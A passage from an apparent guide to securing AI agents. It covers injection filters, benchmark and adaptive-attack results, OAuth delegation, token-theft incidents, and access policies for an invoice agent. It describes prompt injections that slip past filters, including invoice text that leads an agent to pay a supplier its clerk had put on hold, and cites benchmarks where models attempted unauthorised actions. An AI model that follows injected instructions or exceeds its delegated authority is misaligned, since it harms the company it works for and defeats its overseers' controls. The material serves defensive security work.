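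Most current filters use machine learning instead of lists of phrases. Some are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks. Others are large language models prompted to look for injections. These generally handle unfamiliar attacks better, but they cost more and respond more slowly. Both kinds are models that read text the attacker wrote, so they can make mistakes for the same reasons as the agent.

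### False alarms and repeated attempts

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are attacks, and a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other inputs. It would catch 95 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real.

Catching every attack would add only five real alerts, so it would barely change the share of alerts that are real. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the filter flagged 0.01% of harmless inputs instead of 1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of all alerts would be real.

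False alarms become a bigger problem as traffic grows. The invoice agent reads 400 invoices a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means four wrongly flagged invoices, which the clerk could review in a few minutes. If the gateway filters the results of all 2,400 daily tool calls, the number rises to 24. A company with a hundred such agents would have 2,400 false alarms a day and would have to either assign staff to review them or let the filter block legitimate work without review.

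The 5% of attacks that the filter misses are a separate problem because an attacker can try again, for example by sending 50 emails to an invoice mailbox at almost no cost. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the filter catches all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 92%.

Real attempts are not fully independent, since a filter that catches one version of a text will probably catch similar versions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, very strong attacks succeeded against this Anthropic model 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Repeated attempts helped the attacker less than that, but 100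 attempts still raised the success rate thirteenfold.

An attack that gets past the filter succeeds only if the model follows it. If the model followed only one in ten of the texts that got through, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts would fall from 92% to about 22%. This is the main argument for combining a filter with a resistant model, though it assumes that texts that get past the filter are no more likely than others to work on the model.

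### Tests of filters placed around tools

In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (October 2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested two filters at the points where an agent exchanges data with its tools. Both were language models that used fixed prompts and needed no special training. The Minimizer receives the user's task and the arguments of a proposed tool call, and removes private information that the task doesn't require. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to remove any suspected injection before passing it to the agent.

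The main test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 949 security tests in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack messaging environments. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Existing injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
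| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The existing detector stopped most attacks but halved the ordinary work the agent could complete. The Sanitizer did much better on both measures. The agent's completion rate for ordinary work appeared to fall by about nine percentage points with the Sanitizer on, but this figure is uncertain because results varied by more than five points in either direction. The researchers examined nine tasks that repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer on and attributed seven of the failures to the agent and two to deleted information.

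The Sanitizer alone stopped every attack, so adding the Minimizer only reduced the amount of work completed. The Minimizer might be more useful against attacks that the Sanitizer misses, because it checks what the agent sends instead of what the agent reads.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe the result as perfect security on four public benchmarks, but by their own figures, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded on one of them, Agent Security Bench. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool does nothing harmful, and forces those tools on agents that didn't choose them. When the team let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate dropped from 73.6% to 9.3%.

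AgentDojo had faults too. In some tests the injected text replaced the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent couldn't complete the task even if it ignored the attack. The researchers concluded that existing benchmarks were too easy, and built a harder test for AgentDojo's Slack tasks. It began with standard attacks, moved on to more deceptive ones, and finished with an automated attacker that knew about the defence and revised its text over ten rounds. The Sanitizer stopped all the standard attacks, but by the end 30% of attacks had succeeded. The figure for PromptArmor, another filter that uses a language model, was 75.5%.

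### Tests against attackers who adapt

A determined attacker could easily go beyond ten rounds of revision. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave attackers far more computing power and let them adjust to each defence. The defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

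Four of the defences were injection filters. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Stacking several filters didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful attack texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many more legitimate documents.

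The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. Together, the participants succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

In these tests, the automated attacker could try many versions of a text, and against the filters it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger writing to an invoice mailbox usually gets much less feedback, so the percentages don't mean that nine out of ten malicious emails would get through. They do show that a well-equipped attacker can find attacks that work. Nasr and colleagues didn't test the Sanitizer, but their results suggest that its 30% failure rate would rise against a stronger attacker.

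### Results on newer models

Models themselves have become more resistant to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, across 41 scenarios involving tool calls, programming and computer use. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so switching to another supplier's model may not offer much protection.

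The agent's environment seems to matter at least as much as the model. VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which measured the same kind of attack in different settings. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the attack had a 17.8% chance of succeeding on a single attempt and a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Added safeguards reduced the chance of success within 200 attempts to 57.1%.

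TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference in OpenAI's tests. GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an injection came directly through the chat, but it failed more often when the injection came through tools and outside content. The invoice agent receives nearly all its text this way.

Later models have improved further. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results compare models with each other, but to estimate its risk, a company needs to know how often injections succeed in its own setting.

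The October benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) gives a less encouraging average across older and newer models. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded 19.6% of the time when a language model judged the outcomes, and 15.4% of the time according to automated checks. The average includes weak models such as GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't represent the best ones available. Attacks also disrupted ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of tasks without an injection and 62.6% with one, as judged by the language model. An attack that steals nothing could therefore still stop an accounts department from paying a supplier.

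### The case for keeping filters

Developers can accept all this evidence and still defend their use of filters. Few attackers have the resources of Nasr's team, and the team considers filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A filter that blocks copied attack texts forces other attackers to spend time developing new ones.

Failed attempts also produce alerts. With a filter that misses 5% of independent attempts, an attacker would trigger 19 alerts on average before the first success. Those 19 alerts are easy to overlook among thousands of false alarms, but they would stand out if they all concerned one supplier's address in the same week. David C similarly argues that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal it early.

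An attacker may avoid triggering this warning by using many addresses, or by practising privately on a copy of the filter and sending only an attack that works. Of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, only Model Armor is proprietary.

Alerts from argument checks are likely to be more informative than alerts from injection filters. Many harmless invoices contain wording that resembles an injection, but a payment call with an unknown bank account has few innocent explanations other than a supplier changing banks. A reviewer with limited time should probably start with the calls that argument checks rejected.

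Companies can reduce the disruption from false alarms by copying a practice from WAFs. The Core Rule Set can run its stricter rules without counting them towards the blocking score, so administrators can see which legitimate requests those rules would have stopped. An accounts department could likewise run an injection filter on its own mail for a few weeks before letting it block anything. It should test the whole chain of filters together, because one can interfere with another. Kim and colleagues give the example of a sanitiser that deletes safety instructions that a later filter depends on.

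The Directorate also recommends injection filters, but says input controls only partly mitigate the risks. David C advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Argument checks are one way to do this, and other designs limit the damage by controlling which data can influence an action. He suggests that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

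### Identifying agents that visit a website

Companies also run WAFs in front of their own websites, which other people's agents now visit. If the invoice agent begins checking prices online, each supplier's WAF has to either admit or block it. WAFs have traditionally identified automated visitors by their network address and by a header that names the software. Addresses are as unreliable here as in firewall rules, and any program can copy another's header.

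Web Bot Auth, a scheme under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, replaces these clues with a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key in a directory on its own website. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the private key, and a signature copied from a request to one site won't work on another. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in 2025.

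With this information, a supplier could let known operators' agents read its catalogue, limit their request rate and turn away unsigned agents. It would still need its ordinary WAF rules, because an agent following injected instructions signs its requests as usual. The signature also identifies only the agent's operator. If thousands of customers use the same service, the supplier can't tell from the signature which of them sent the agent, or whether that person is allowed to place an order.

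## Single sign-on: letting an agent act for a person

A company can identify the people behind its own agents more easily than a supplier's website can, because its staff already log in to every application through one identity provider. When the invoice agent schedules a payment on the payments clerk's behalf, the finance system must identify both the agent and the clerk.

### From a login to a limited token

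SAML, the format that OASIS approved in 2002, still carries many company logins. OpenID Connect does the same job for newer applications. Suppose the clerk opens the finance system in a browser:

1. The finance system redirects the browser to the company's identity provider.
2. The provider checks the clerk's password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone.
3. The provider sends the browser back to the finance system with a one-time code.
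4. The finance system exchanges the code for an ID token. This is a short signed statement that identifies the clerk, the provider, the application it is for and the time it expires.
5. The finance system verifies the signature with the provider's public key and opens a session.

When the clerk opens another application, the provider finds the existing session and skips the password.

An ID token establishes who logged in, and only the application named in it should accept it. To use a service on somebody's behalf, an application needs a different token, which OAuth provides. Suppose the clerk wants a calendar application to show when payments are due. The calendar could ask for the clerk's finance password, but it could then do everything the clerk can.

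With OAuth, the calendar sends the clerk's browser to the finance system's authorisation server, which issues access tokens, and requests a scope that only allows reading due dates. The clerk logs in there and approves the request. The calendar receives a one-time code, exchanges it for an access token and attaches the token to each later request. The calendar never handles the clerk's password, and the finance system would reject the request if the calendar tried to schedule a payment.

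Someone might intercept the one-time code on its way back, so OAuth has a safeguard called PKCE. The calendar generates a secret and sends a hash of it with the first request. To redeem the code, it must then send the secret itself, which an eavesdropper can't do.

In OAuth, an agent that calls a service is another client application. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, concludes that the existing standards work well when the agent and its services belong to one organisation and a person is present. They work less well when an agent operates across organisations, runs unattended or serves several people at once.

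### Whose name goes on the payment

The simplest way to connect an agent is to give it the clerk's password or let it work in a browser where the clerk has already logged in. The finance system then can't distinguish the agent from the clerk, so it records the clerk as having scheduled every payment. The agent also has all of the clerk's permissions, even those the task doesn't need. South calls this impersonation and wants delegation to replace it. Impersonation is hard to avoid with browser agents because they use the same pages and sessions as a person.

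Giving the agent its own account makes the records accurate and suits work that no particular person requested, such as reading the shared mailbox overnight. But the account has the same permissions no matter who gives the instruction. An intern who isn't allowed to schedule payments could ask the agent to schedule one, and the agent would become a confused deputy, as the software-update agent did when an insider had it delete firewall logs.

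A delegated token identifies both the clerk and the agent, so the finance system can apply both sets of limits, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out the clerk.

| Credential the agent uses | Who appears in the payment record | What the agent can do | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's password or session | The clerk | Everything the clerk can | Change the password and end the clerk's sessions |
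| The agent's own account | The agent | Whatever the account allows, for anyone who can instruct it | Disable the account |
| A delegated token | The clerk, with the agent acting | Only what the token's scope allows | Revoke the agent's authority to act for the clerk |

Few companies seem to give agents their own identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The rest let agents inherit credentials from people.

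One agent may need more than one arrangement. The invoice agent can use its own account for the mailbox and the contracts, because that work is the same whoever is on shift. It needs a delegated token for payments, because the company holds a particular clerk responsible for each payment.

### Delegated access for one payment

The agent has matched the packaging supplier's €4,800 invoice to the contract and is ready to schedule the payment. The company's identity provider supports token exchange, an OAuth extension that lets a program trade one token for another. The process goes as follows:

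1. The agent's program proves its own identity with SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities. Software on the server checks properties of the process, such as which program file it came from, and issues a certificate or signed token that soon expires. Nobody has to store a permanent password for the agent.
2. The clerk logs in to the agent's program through SSO, and the program receives an ID token for the clerk.
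3. The program sends both proofs to the identity provider and requests a token for scheduling payments through the payment tool's server.
4. The provider verifies the proofs and checks that the company allows this agent to act for this clerk at that server. It then signs a new token.
5. The program attaches the new token to its tool call, and the payment tool's server checks the token before it runs the function.

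The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "clerk-207",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-tool",
  "scope": "payments:schedule",
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796634300,
  "jti": "7f3c91"
}
```

Real tokens usually have web addresses in some of these fields. The provider's signature covers all of these fields, so changing any of them makes the signature invalid.

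| Field | Meaning | What the payment tool's server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Issuer | Accepts only the company's identity provider, and verifies the signature with its key |
| sub | Subject, the person whose authority this is | Applies the clerk's own limits |
| act | Actor, the agent using that authority | Applies the agent's limits and records its name |
| aud | Audience, the service the token is for | Refuses any token meant for another service |
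| scope | Permitted kind of action | Checks that it covers scheduling payments |
| iat, exp | Times of issue and expiry, in seconds since 1970 | Refuses the token after five minutes |
| jti | Unique number of this token | Can use it to trace the token or detect reuse |

The agent's conventional program handles all of these steps, so the token doesn't have to enter the model's input. If it stays out, instructions hidden in an invoice can't make the model reveal it.

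SPIFFE identifies a running process, which may be one of thousands of copies of the same agent. Otsuka and colleagues regard such identification as the most mature part of agent identity, but they point out that it doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. The process keeps the same SPIFFE identity after it reads a malicious invoice.

Short token lifetimes are easy to manage while the clerk is at work. With five-minute tokens, the program needs only about 96 in an eight-hour day. Invoices that arrive at night are harder to deal with. OAuth systems usually handle these with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the program can exchange for new access tokens while the person is away. This lets the agent keep working, but anyone who steals the refresh token may also be able to use it to get access tokens. The company might prefer to let the agent prepare payments overnight under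 its own account and schedule them once a clerk has logged in.

If three clerks share the mailbox, the company also has to decide whose name goes on each payment. OAuth and OpenID Connect were designed for individual users, and South found no popular protocol for an agent that works for a team.

### Tokens for tool servers

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), last revised on 28 July, sets the rules for using OAuth with MCP tool servers. It makes authorisation optional, so a server that follows MCP may accept requests from anyone who can reach it. If the server requires a token, it refuses the agent's first request and replies with directions to its authorisation server. The reply should also list the scope the request needs. The agent's program then goes through the browser login and approval described above.

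The authorisation server establishes who the user is and what permissions they have granted. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, explains that the tool server still has to check each token and apply its own rules.

The agent's program must specify which tool server a token is for when it requests the token, and a tool server must refuse tokens intended for any other server. A tool server also must not pass the agent's token on to another service. Otherwise, someone running a malicious clock tool could take the token the agent sends to the tool and use it to schedule payments.

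This ban leaves the payment tool's server without a token for the finance system behind it. It could get one through a second token exchange, but South reported in October 2025 that MCP hadn't fully standardised this step and that developers often built their own solutions. Authority now passes from the clerk to the agent and then to the payment tool. Each handover should narrow the permissions. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth deals well with one handover, but no deployed standard verifies a longer chain.

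Permissions can also build up during a task. If a token's scope is too narrow, the tool server replies with the required scope, and the agent's program can request a new token. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends requesting the new scope along with all the earlier ones, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that needs to correct one contract record may therefore keep permission to edit contracts long afterwards. This is in tension with least privilege, which the same specification recommends. A developer could instead request a separate token for the unusual step and discard it after use.

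These rules apply to servers that an agent reaches over the web. A tool server that runs on the agent's own machine should instead take its credentials from its environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. These credentials are often static keys.

### Letting the company approve connections

With ordinary OAuth, each employee approves each connection, and the company's identity provider has no record of it. A clerk could connect an agent to an outside service, and the security team might not know for months.

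The identity assertion grant, set out in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), gives the identity provider a part in this decision. (A JWT is a signed token of the kind shown above.) The paper describes the grant as an extension of the trust that already exists for SSO. If a service trusts the company's provider to identify its users, it can also trust the provider's statement that an agent may connect for one of them.

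Suppose the finance system is a cloud product whose vendor runs the payment tool's server and issues its own access tokens. The company's provider can no longer issue the final token itself, so the agent needs one more step:

1. The clerk logs in to the agent's program through SSO, as before.
2. The program sends the clerk's ID token to the company's provider and requests an assertion for the vendor's authorisation server.
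3. The provider checks whether an administrator has allowed this agent to act for this clerk at the vendor, and with what scope. If so, it signs the assertion.
4. The program presents the assertion to the vendor's authorisation server, which verifies the signature. It also checks the issuer, the audience, the client application, the expiry time and the assertion's unique number, according to Anthropic's guide for developers of tool servers.
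5. The vendor's server applies its own policy, which may be narrower, and issues an access token.

The clerk sees no approval screen at the vendor, which removes one source of repeated consent requests. The decision to approve a connection moves from an employee who wants to finish a task to an administrator who can compare all the company's connections.

MCP has adopted the method as an extension. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable and that its adopters included Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta. The first implementation was for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. An administrator approves a tool server once, and employees gain access through the groups and roles they already have.

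The grant is less exact than the token for the invoice agent above. It must identify the user and the client application, but the field for a separate actor is optional, and Parecki and colleagues leave its rules to later extensions. If the company runs two agents through the same application, the vendor may not be able to tell them apart.

A company that approves access centrally also can't always revoke it immediately. In the draft's example of an AI agent, the assertion expires after one minute, but the access token the agent receives in exchange lasts 24 hours. If the company dismisses the clerk at noon, its provider will refuse to issue new assertions. But a token the vendor issued at 11:55 could still work until the next morning, unless the vendor cancels it or checks the clerk's status.

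The specifications are at different stages:

| Specification | Use for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | Limited access and login | Published standards |
| Token exchange | Trading the clerk's token for one that the agent can use | Published standard |
| DPoP | Tying a token to a private key | Published standard |
| SPIFFE | Identifying the agent's running program | Open specification, ready for production use |
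| OAuth 2.1 | The stricter version that MCP follows | Still a draft when MCP's July 2026 revision cited it |
| MCP authorisation | Tokens for tool servers | Final revision of 28 July 2026, optional |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Central approval of tool servers | Stable MCP extension |
| Identity assertion grant | The assertion behind that extension | Working-group draft, version 04 of 21 May 2026 |

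The stable MCP extension therefore depends on an unfinished document. Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) expire after six months unless updated, and version 04 was set to expire on 22 November 2026. It builds on a more general draft for carrying identity between organisations, which is further along. The IETF (2026) invited final comments on the general draft until 11 May.

Most of the underlying ideas are old, so adopting them early should be less risky. The Agentic AI Foundation says even the July revision of MCP authorisation refines long-standing OAuth practice and introduces no fundamentally new concepts.

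### What a stolen token is worth

An API key is a long random string that a service accepts until somebody deletes it. Companies like these static keys because they are easy to set up, but agents make them more dangerous. An agent that can read files and run commands may find a key in a settings file, and a prompt injection could make the agent send it to an attacker. If twenty agents share a key, the logs won't show which one used it, and cancelling the key stops all twenty.

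An ordinary OAuth access token is a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it until it expires. MCP's specification uses bearer tokens. Suppose an attacker copies the invoice agent's payment token at 10:00, one minute after the provider issued it. The token has a five-minute lifetime, so it stops working at 10:04. Its audience restriction limits it to the payment tool, so the attacker can't read contracts with it. But a program can schedule hundreds of payments in four minutes.

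DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) deals with those four minutes. The agent's program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When the authorisation server issues a token, it includes a fingerprint of the public key. The program signs a proof for every request, stating the type of request, its destination and the time. The receiving server checks that the proof is fresh, matches the request, and was signed with the private key that corresponds to the fingerprint in the token. An attacker who has only the token can't produce a valid proof.

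DPoP doesn't stop an attacker who can copy both the private key and the token, so the key should be stored where ordinary programs can't export it, such as in a security chip. DPoP also doesn't help if the attacker controls the agent itself, because the agent's program will sign the proofs as usual.

Refresh tokens need at least as much protection as access tokens, since one refresh token can outlast many access tokens. If a company shortens access tokens to five minutes but keeps a year-long refresh token in the same database, the change provides very little protection against someone who copies the database.

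### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Two thefts from AI products show the harm these weaknesses can cause. In both, the attackers took tokens that a vendor held for its customers, and neither vendor reported that prompt injection was involved.

Drift, sold by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded content from several code repositories. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems.

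From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who traced the thefts for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the attacker then searched the data for passwords, Amazon access keys and other credentials that could enable further thefts. A Google analyst told Cybersecurity Dive that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

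The attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, all of which their owners had connected to Drift. The stolen tokens couldn't open any other accounts at the same companies. With an administrator's password, the attacker could have done far wider damage.

Restricting where the tokens could be used would probably have limited the thefts most directly. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known set of network addresses, and many of the attacker's connections came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A service that accepted Drift's tokens only from the known addresses would have refused those connections. DPoP could have had a similar effect if the private keys had been outside the environment the attacker entered. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft hadn't explained why the tokens were in that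 environment.

Narrower scopes would have reduced what each token exposed. A chat agent on a website may need to record a new sales contact, but it probably doesn't need to export support cases in bulk. One of the attacker's queries requested up to 10,000 cases.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began. Salesloft managed the OAuth keys centrally, so it could invalidate every affected token itself, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel each key in each outside service. Revocation also didn't change the passwords that the attacker had already found in the exported data, so their owners had to change each one.

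### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Context.ai offered a consumer product whose agents built documents and could act in a user's other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, was not a customer. But at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in the product's cloud environment, called in investigators and shut the product down. It realised only in April, partly through information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens as well. Shutting down an application doesn't by itself cancel tokens that another company issued to it.

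According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. These gave access to customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often store database passwords and API keys. The attacker could decrypt the variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive.

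Vercel did not say how many customers were affected in total. It first identified a limited subset of customers and later found a small number of further accounts. The theft from Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after it published its first findings.

The missing control was probably a rule requiring an administrator to approve outside applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* states that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions in the company's Google Workspace. With an approval rule, the connection would have failed unless someone on Vercel's security team agreed to give a consumer product access to a work account. Customers could also have limited the damage by marking their secrets as sensitive.

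The identity assertion grant wouldn't have helped on its own, because the employee used the ordinary approval screen. Parecki and colleagues describe an agent that falls back to that screen when a service doesn't support the grant. A company that wants central approval therefore has to block employees from approving outside applications themselves, and accept that some useful tools will wait for review.

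### When every check on the token passes

Login and central revocation work for agents much as they do for employees. If the invoice agent misbehaves, an administrator can disable its identity in one place, and the provider will refuse the next token exchange. With five-minute tokens, the agent loses access to payments within five minutes, and the clerk can keep working. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, could also be used to remove agents' accounts in other systems.

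But SSO rests on the assumption that the person who logged in is doing the work, and a delegated token only partly solves the problem when an agent does it instead. Suppose the clerk tells the agent to hold all payments to the packaging supplier until the two companies settle a dispute over a damaged delivery. The supplier's next invoice includes a sentence saying the dispute is over. The agent acts on that sentence and schedules the €4,800 payment.

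The agent has done the opposite of what the clerk asked, using a genuine, minute-old token that is for the right server and covers scheduling payments. The agent's program has signed a valid proof for the request, and the payment record correctly shows that the agent acted for the clerk.

An ordinary application avoids much of this trouble because the clerk presses a button for a particular payment. South points out that a button press is a clear record of what the user wanted, whereas an agent has to infer this from messages and documents. The clerk's morning login covered every payment that the agent might schedule that day. Stopping this particular payment would require a rule about the supplier or the payment itself.

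## Identity and access management: deciding what an agent may do

The rule that could have stopped the disputed €4,800 payment belongs in identity and access management (IAM). SSO has already established that the request comes from the invoice agent, acting for the clerk. The IAM system then decides whether the agent may schedule this payment on the clerk's behalf. Much of this software works the same way for agents as for people, but choosing an agent's permissions is harder because nobody knows in advance what steps it will take.

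### Roles, attributes and relationships

With role-based access control, an administrator creates an "invoice processor" role, gives it permission to use the four tools and assigns the agent to it. An auditor can read this setup in a minute. But the role's "schedule payments" permission covers a payment of €4.8 million as well as one of €48. The administrator could create a separate role for each combination of supplier and spending limit, but 300 suppliers and three limits would require 900 roles.

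Attribute-based access control instead allows a request only if it meets set conditions. A rule might let the agent schedule a payment if the supplier is active, the amount is at most €5,000 and the clerk is on shift. That one rule covers all 300 suppliers. But it depends on accurate records, and anyone who can mark a supplier as active can change what the agent may do without editing the rule.

Relationship-based access control derives permissions from links between people and things. Suppose an agent acts for a clerk on the packaging team, the team manages the packaging supplier's account, and a contract belongs to that account. The system can follow these links from the agent to the contract and let the agent read it. When the clerk moves to the transport team, an administrator changes one link, and both the clerk and the agent lose access to the packaging contracts.

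*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) bases its design for agents on relationships. It uses OpenFGA, open-source software modelled on Google's Zanzibar, which can attach a condition such as an expiry time to a relationship. OpenFGA can also represent roles as groups and many attribute rules as conditions on relationships, so a company can keep its existing rules. Each delegation from one agent to another must narrow the authority.

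A company will probably need a mixture of access controls, because least privilege applies at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists levels including the tools an agent can see, the arguments it can pass and the data it gets back. Roles work well for controlling access to tools, and attributes work well for restricting arguments. Returned data is easy to overlook. If the invoice agent needs one price and the contract tool returns the whole document, the agent has more access than its task requires, even though its permission to search is correct.

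### The intersection of three limits

When the agent acts for the clerk, its effective permission is the intersection of three sets:

effective permission = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task allows

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to question a packaging bill that doesn't match the contract. The company's standard permission set for this kind of task applies to all suppliers and lets the agent correct their contact details.

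| Action | Clerk | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Search packaging contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email the supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Search transport contracts | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Correct a supplier's contact details | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Schedule a payment | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

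Each set contains five actions, but only three are in all of them. Numeric limits combine the same way. If the clerk may schedule payments up to €10,000 and the agent up to €5,000, the agent can schedule payments only up to €5,000 for the clerk.

The user's permissions prevent an intern from using the agent to do something the intern can't do directly. The agent's permissions matter most when the user is senior, because a finance director's agent shouldn't be able to do everything the director can. When the task is only a query, the task's permissions prevent hidden text in an invoice from getting the agent to make a payment. The task's permissions are the hardest to define because they have to be derived from an instruction in ordinary language.

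Ibrahim and Li require checking both the agent's identity and its delegated authority for every action. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, combines a limit on each role's permissions with a classifier that reads the task. Noyan also prohibits certain combinations of permissions, since two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Searching contracts and emailing outsiders are one example, but an invoice agent needs both to query a bill, so banning the combination would prevent it from doing so.

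When the agent reads the mailbox overnight under its own account, no user's permissions limit what it can do. The company should therefore give that account narrower permissions than the agent can use when a clerk is present.

### One payment through a decision point

Many agents have no check of this kind by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of the agent-building frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent has, but none checked by default whether the values in a particular call were authorised. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's.

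A company could write this policy for the invoice agent's payment tool:

```text
Allow "schedule payment" only if:
  the user is a payments clerk
  the agent is invoice-agent
  the payee is on the approved supplier list
  the payee is not on the payment hold list
  the amount is a number above 0 and no more than €5,000
  the payment reference is new
Otherwise, refuse.
```

The argument checks at a gateway ask whether a payment is valid. This policy also asks who is making it. Suppose the clerk has put the packaging supplier on the hold list, and the agent reads the sentence claiming that the dispute is over:

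1. **Caller.** The agent's program sends a payment call with its token. The enforcement point in front of the payment tool verifies the token and identifies clerk 207 and the invoice agent.
2. **Action.** It passes the request, "schedule payment", to the policy decision point.
3. **Arguments.** The request names the packaging supplier and €4,800.
4. **Context.** The decision point looks up the clerk's role, the two supplier lists and earlier payment references in the company's own records. It doesn't accept the agent's account of them.
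5. **Verdict.** The supplier is on the hold list, so the decision point refuses. The enforcement point blocks the call and returns the reason, which the agent can pass on to the clerk.

The supplier's sentence influenced the model but couldn't change the hold list. Mellafe Zuvic's own decision point, ScopeGate, also keeps language models out of the decision. It checks the tool, the permitted values, the amount and a key that prevents duplicate requests, and refuses any request that fails a check or causes an error.

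Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 crafted calls and then with a model that revised its attacks over 40 rounds after seeing the reasons for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls and all 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts, and it allowed all ten harmless calls in a separate test. These are small tests by the system's own developer. A stronger argument for such a check is its simplicity, since comparing a payee with a fixed list gives the same answer however persuasive the invoice is.

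The check matters more with cheaper models, which a company that processes thousands of invoices has an obvious reason to choose. In a related benchmark, 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

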